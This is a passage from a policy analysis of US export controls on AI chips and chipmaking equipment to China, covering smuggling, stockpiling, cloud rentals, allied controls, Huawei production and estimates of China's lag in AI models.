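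Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)). The testimony confirmed that smuggling happens but not how much. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips went to Megaspeed, and McGuire found the answers evasive. The inquiry continues, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

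### Goods bought before a rule took effect

China's legal purchases are the best-documented part of the total because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 rule. It estimates that they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s (the chip DeepSeek used) in the following year, and then 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

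Most buyers presumably wanted the chips for immediate use, so not all of this was stockpiling. But none of the rules affected chips that had already arrived. Licensed sales have added little since. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026, far below the 850,000 the volume cap would allow.

HBM was also legal to buy until December 2024 and is easy to store. The estimates above count processors but not stockpiled memory, and this omission matters because HBM is a bottleneck.

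The evidence of hoarding is clearest for chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) found that the leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers all kept increasing their sales in China as the controls tightened, and faster than they did elsewhere. Most likely, Chinese factories were buying early because Washington had said it would update the rules every year. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, two Dutch suppliers, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

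Stockpiled chipmaking machines stay useful longer than stockpiled GPUs. A GPU loses value as faster ones appear, but a lithography machine can keep making chips for many years if someone supplies parts and maintenance.

### Chips made abroad for Huawei

Huawei designs AI chips but needs a factory to make them, and US rules prevent TSMC from serving it. When CNAS published its smuggling study in June 2025, TSMC was under investigation over chips it had made for Huawei. A factory that receives a design from an unfamiliar company may not know who wants the finished chips.

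ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips, equivalent to 700,000 H100s, without separating those made by TSMC from those made in China. The total is therefore a rough upper limit on how many finished Ascends had come through this route by then, and the true number could be far lower.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list or the factory can show otherwise. McGuire says Washington did not fully enforce these restrictions. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways a factory can overcome the presumption.

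### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as the provider was based outside China. The usual bans on military users and blacklisted companies still applied. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Each B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

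ChinaTalk reached its estimate of about a million H100-equivalents by adding up known projects, the biggest being a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk calls this figure the most uncertain of all. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to find a minimum and a maximum instead. Reported deals give a minimum of 670,000. For the maximum, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted those in China, those owned by companies that don't rent them out, and those reserved for American AI labs, which left about nine million. King thinks the true number is probably near the minimum, but cloud providers don't publish it.

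ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use distant chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data. This objection seems weak, because the chips that train a model must constantly exchange data with one another but can all sit in the same building in Malaysia. The Carnegie researchers also report that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia.

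The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except when the user is an American-headquartered company.
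- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The limit of twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s, so Tencent's Japanese deal would exceed it many times over. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if the operator has networked them to work as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent up to 758 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would be much less useful for training a large model, but good enough for running a finished one, which needs far fewer chips per copy.

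The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and that knowledge fell short in the Megaspeed case if the allegations are true. McGuire points out that US rules still don't stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, Aivres, is the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List and was a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

Some policymakers want chips that can report their location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses this idea with researchers at Georgetown. Location checks could expose a chip moved from Malaysia to China, but they would not reveal who was renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

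How firmly Washington will apply the rule is uncertain, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues. The firm also calls the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable."

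### Why the Netherlands and Japan matter

Washington can restrict Nvidia directly, but it shares control of chipmaking equipment with its allies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Tokyo Electron of Japan is a leading supplier of machines for other steps, such as coating and etching. According to CSIS, Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15% by another estimate, and almost all of what they supplied was for older kinds of chips.

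The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded it to cancel an export licence for SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. After issuing its October 2022 rules, Washington asked the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion machines, which print through a film of water and are a generation behind EUV. It added two older models a year later.

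These allied rules are narrower than the American ones. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston of CSIS, 2025) attributes part of the difference to law. Most allied systems grew out of international agreements against weapons of mass destruction, and members of those agreements must decide unanimously what to list. Allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule.

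Servicing is another gap in the controls. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American goods are involved. That rule does not cover a Dutch engineer working for ASML. Limits on servicing are also one of the few measures that could still affect the machines China has already stockpiled.

The American rules also restrict exports of some equipment to all of China. The Dutch and Japanese governments judge licence applications individually, so they can refuse a machine to one factory and allow it to another that promises to make ordinary chips. Such promises raise the same doubts as civilian buyers' assurances about AI chips, and one factory could also pass equipment to another.

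### Should Washington press harder?

The argument for pressing allies is that China will otherwise buy from them whatever America withholds. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said she had to make sure that "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". Allen and Goldston add that legal limits don't fully explain the gap, because allies generally have the power to introduce some further controls. The allies' willingness and capacity to enforce them also matter.

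Washington could also act without allied consent. Since December 2024 the foreign direct product rule has covered foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, a term that includes practically every chip in the world. Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but could withdraw the exemption. The MATCH Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would ban exports of all ASML immersion machines to China, and McGuire at CFR expects it to pass by the end of 2026.

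The allies have reasons to resist. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales in China, where their business has been growing faster than elsewhere. Chinese officials have also repeatedly threatened countries that consider joining the American controls, and Japan's four months without Chinese gallium showed that Beijing can act on such threats.

Critics of the controls also fear that losing foreign suppliers would push China to build its own machines. The CSIS study of equipment makers gives good reasons to doubt that this effect is decisive. In 2015, before the main controls existed, China was already aiming to make its own immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. It also came to dominate solar manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted. The study accepts that the controls made Chinese firms more eager to replace foreign suppliers, but they also made foreign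 parts and expertise harder to get.

The allies' best argument against restricting their own companies may be that Washington is inconsistent. The Netherlands and Japan would have to give up sales permanently, while the United States has approved exports of the H200 in return for a 25% fee. If Washington will trade its controls for money or a better deal with Beijing, an ally that restricts its companies risks losing the Chinese market and then seeing American firms return to it.

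## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though nobody can say by how many months. China has far less computing power than the United States, and DeepSeek's founder reportedly calls this the main cause of its lag. Yet in late 2026 the best Chinese models are only about six to nine months behind the best American ones. Analysts disagree about whether that means the controls are working and whether Washington should let China buy chips like the H20 and H200.

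### Three views of the controls

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls work and that loosening them is a mistake. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead rests on computing power alone. He calls Huawei's weakness as a chip supplier "evidence that the controls are working". Gregory Allen of CSIS also supports strong controls but expects less from them. In March 2025 he still expected an American lead of no more than a year or two.

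Charles Wessner, also of CSIS, thinks controls can only delay China. In April 2025 he, Sujai Shivakumar and Thomas Howell argued that the controls also speed up Chinese self-reliance and cost American chip companies revenue they use to pay for research. Wessner now wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Chatham House (2026) goes further and says a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI.

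Nvidia, the Trump administration and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue for selling China chips that are below the frontier so that Chinese companies stay dependent on American suppliers. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and his allies believe tighter controls would instead hasten China's self-reliance. A contributor to CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* similarly called the controls "a self-inflicted wound", saying they reduce American leverage.

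In his gallium studies, Brian Hart does not assess whether the controls slow Chinese AI, so the studies don't put him in any of these camps. He and his co-authors come closest to McGuire when they warn that Beijing could use gallium to win concessions on the controls. Most of the press coverage CSIS listed for Hart between February and August 2026 was about other subjects, including Taiwan, China's armed forces and the war in Iran.

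### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which seemed to narrow the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, on a public leaderboard. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, and Moonshot had published those results itself.

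More recent estimates still show a lag. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, so this is a reasonable proxy for China's lag, but only in cybersecurity. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

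| Date in 2026 | What the estimate compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier (CAISI) | About 8 months behind |
| July | Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 (scaling01) | Ahead on 12 of 35 benchmarks |
| October | Best open-weight model with top closed models, cybersecurity only (Mantell and Stewart) | 6 to 7 months behind |
| November | Chinese models with competitors (Ahmed) | Up to 9 months behind |

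Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. That is consistent with a lag of several months, because when the leading models all score near the top of a test, a model from last winter can be only a few points below the newest one.

### The missing comparison

None of these measurements shows how much the controls slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how large the gap would be if Washington had never imposed them. The controls account for the whole lag if Chinese laboratories would otherwise have caught up, but they may have done almost nothing if a lack of money or experience would have left those laboratories seven months behind anyway.

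A narrow gap would be unsurprising even if the controls hurt a lot. Followers can catch up with less computing power than the leader used by reading published research and training their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. Chinese companies have also kept some access to American chips through stockpiles, smuggling and rentals abroad, so the present gap reflects the controls as Washington enforced them, and strict enforcement might have produced a wider one.

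Comparing the quality of models also leaves out much of the benefit of computing power. A company with more chips can serve more customers and run more copies of a model at once, so two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how much work those models do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total computing capacity. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

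### Is computing power what holds Chinese laboratories back?

McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors the same thing in May 2026. According to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, he estimated that China was six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent.

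These remarks come from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, but which is probably genuine, at least in outline. 李 and 温 (2026), reporters at China's National Business Daily, wrote in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution which had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round days after the comments spread. The version on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), carries a warning that software transcribed the recording and that figures may be wrong.

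In it, Liang attributes even the talent gap to a shortage of chips, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. He says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies have. This is good evidence that the shortage hurts, although Liang is a founder raising money, which gives him a reason to blame a problem that money can solve.

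It is weaker evidence about the controls. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang also mentioned China's lower investment in AI. If Liang's unit is close to ChinaTalk's, DeepSeek has less than 1% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, so much of its shortage must come from being smaller and poorer than firms such as ByteDance.

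In late 2025, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as Chinese ones on AI data centres. McGuire also attributes this gap mainly to the controls, saying that Chinese companies cannot get the chips to fill the data centres. That is plausible, but the controls can't be the only cause, since American companies also have larger cloud businesses to pay for the buildings.

Chinese laboratories have partly made up for the shortage through design. Moonshot's K3 contains 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. A common approximation puts the calculations needed for training at six times the active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applied it to a model from the Chinese company Meituan,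 with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

K3 would need a little over twice as many operations if Moonshot used a similar amount of text. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order. But the final training run may be a fifth or less of what a laboratory spends on developing a model. Most of the rest goes to experiments and refinement, where Liang says the shortage hurts.

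### Can Huawei and SMIC make enough good chips?

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. The phone proved that SMIC could make advanced chips without EUV lithography, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. But it gave little indication of how many good AI chips SMIC could make, because AI chips are much larger than phone processors.

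A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is about e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If D is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, 82% of dies the size of a phone chip's (1 square centimetre) are good, compared with only 26% of the 6.65-square-centimetre dies used in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two of them.

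Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller dies of about 4 square centimetres, which would raise the rate in this example to 45%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them for this reason, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and the 950 relies more on SMIC. The smaller dies also make the chip slower. By its specifications, the 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

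Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM, while 750,000 use slower memory and the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

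Huawei has still made more chips than some supporters of the controls expected. In December 2025, McGuire treated 800,000 chips for that year as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now considers 800,000 the likely figure, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives almost the same number. McGuire's conclusion still holds because Nvidia has grown so fast that Huawei's share remains tiny.

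How much this matters depends on what the chips are for. Inference, or running a trained model, relies heavily on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much inference as Huawei's best version of the 950, but eight to ten times as much training. Huawei's software for coordinating large numbers of chips in training is also less mature than Nvidia's.

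DeepSeek's experience is the closest thing to direct evidence of a delay. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis says the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model. The controls caused that delay if DeepSeek used Huawei chips because it could not get enough from Nvidia, but China's industrial policy caused it if DeepSeek was trying to please Beijing.

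Meituan has since had more success. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, the model in the calculation above, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham considers this technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, but Meituan hasn't disclosed how long it took or how efficiently the chips ran. The model is competent but well below the frontier. Cunningham estimates that training a model the size of K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's best chips and about five days on the same number of GB300s. Domestic chips can therefore train large models, but they require considerably more time and equipment.

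Even Huawei's largest data centres are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. McGuire says xAI's data centre in Memphis already had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s in late 2025.

### Would China have sought self-reliance anyway?

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, issued in 2015, called for domestic production of core components. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, concludes that Xi's pursuit of self-reliance is not a response to American policy.

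This answers the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but not the claim that they sped it up. A government can subsidise chips for years without persuading companies to use them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. The controls make Western chips harder to get. Each laboratory that switches to Huawei's chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer. According to Epoch AI's more recent study of Huawei, this process is real but at an early stage.

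Wessner and his co-authors are probably right that the controls have strengthened demand for Chinese chips. But Huawei is currently limited by supply. It cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, and extra orders do not give SMIC better lithography machines or China's memory makers more HBM. Better software, however, will still be useful to Huawei when those shortages ease.

The controls also cost Nvidia sales in China, which provided 20% to 25% of its revenue before the controls. But according to McGuire, Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand in late 2025, and a company that can sell everything it makes at home loses little by giving up a foreign market. The loss would grow if American demand weakened.

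### Selling the H20 and H200

Sales of below-frontier chips can make China more dependent only if they replace Chinese chips. As long as Huawei sells everything it can make, an extra Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's total. If China bought all of the about 850,000 H200s allowed under the volume cap, they would supply nearly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output in 2026. McGuire's warning assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026, more than he said China could make on its own in a year until at least 2028.

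The better argument for selling chips to China is that it could keep Huawei's software weak, because engineers who work on Nvidia chips are not finding and fixing Huawei's faults. But this works only if Beijing lets companies buy. McGuire dismissed China's refusal to import the H20 as almost certainly a tactic to win approval for better chips. If so, Chinese companies should have rushed to buy the H200, but imports up to November 2026 were far below the cap. American licence conditions may explain part of the shortfall, which also fits Rhodium Group's view that Beijing is trying to do without American chips. If Rhodium is right, McGuire overestimated the danger of H200 sales, and the administration overestimated how dependent they would make China.

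Washington had other motives besides dependence for allowing H20 sales. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes the sales as part of a June 2025 deal in which China agreed to license rare earth exports. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said Washington had to resume Nvidia sales to get Chinese materials moving again.

### What tighter or looser controls could do by 2030

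How much a delay matters depends partly on what AI companies do with the time. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so a lead of a few months might matter enormously. Huang's side sees it as another step in ordinary progress, in which case a short lead would matter much less.

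Rhodium Group compares two policies. In one, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. By 2027 strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in computing power from six times to 12 times, while under bargaining it would peak at seven. The results for 2030 depend heavily on Chinese chip production:

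| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bargains | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces strictly | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the fear that strict controls backfire. Suppose the backlash were severe, so that strict enforcement was the only reason Chinese production grew quickly and bargaining would have kept it slow. The American advantage in 2030 would still be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead until then. After 2030, however, China would have a stronger chip industry and Washington would have less left to withhold, so Wessner's doubt about a lasting lead would still stand.
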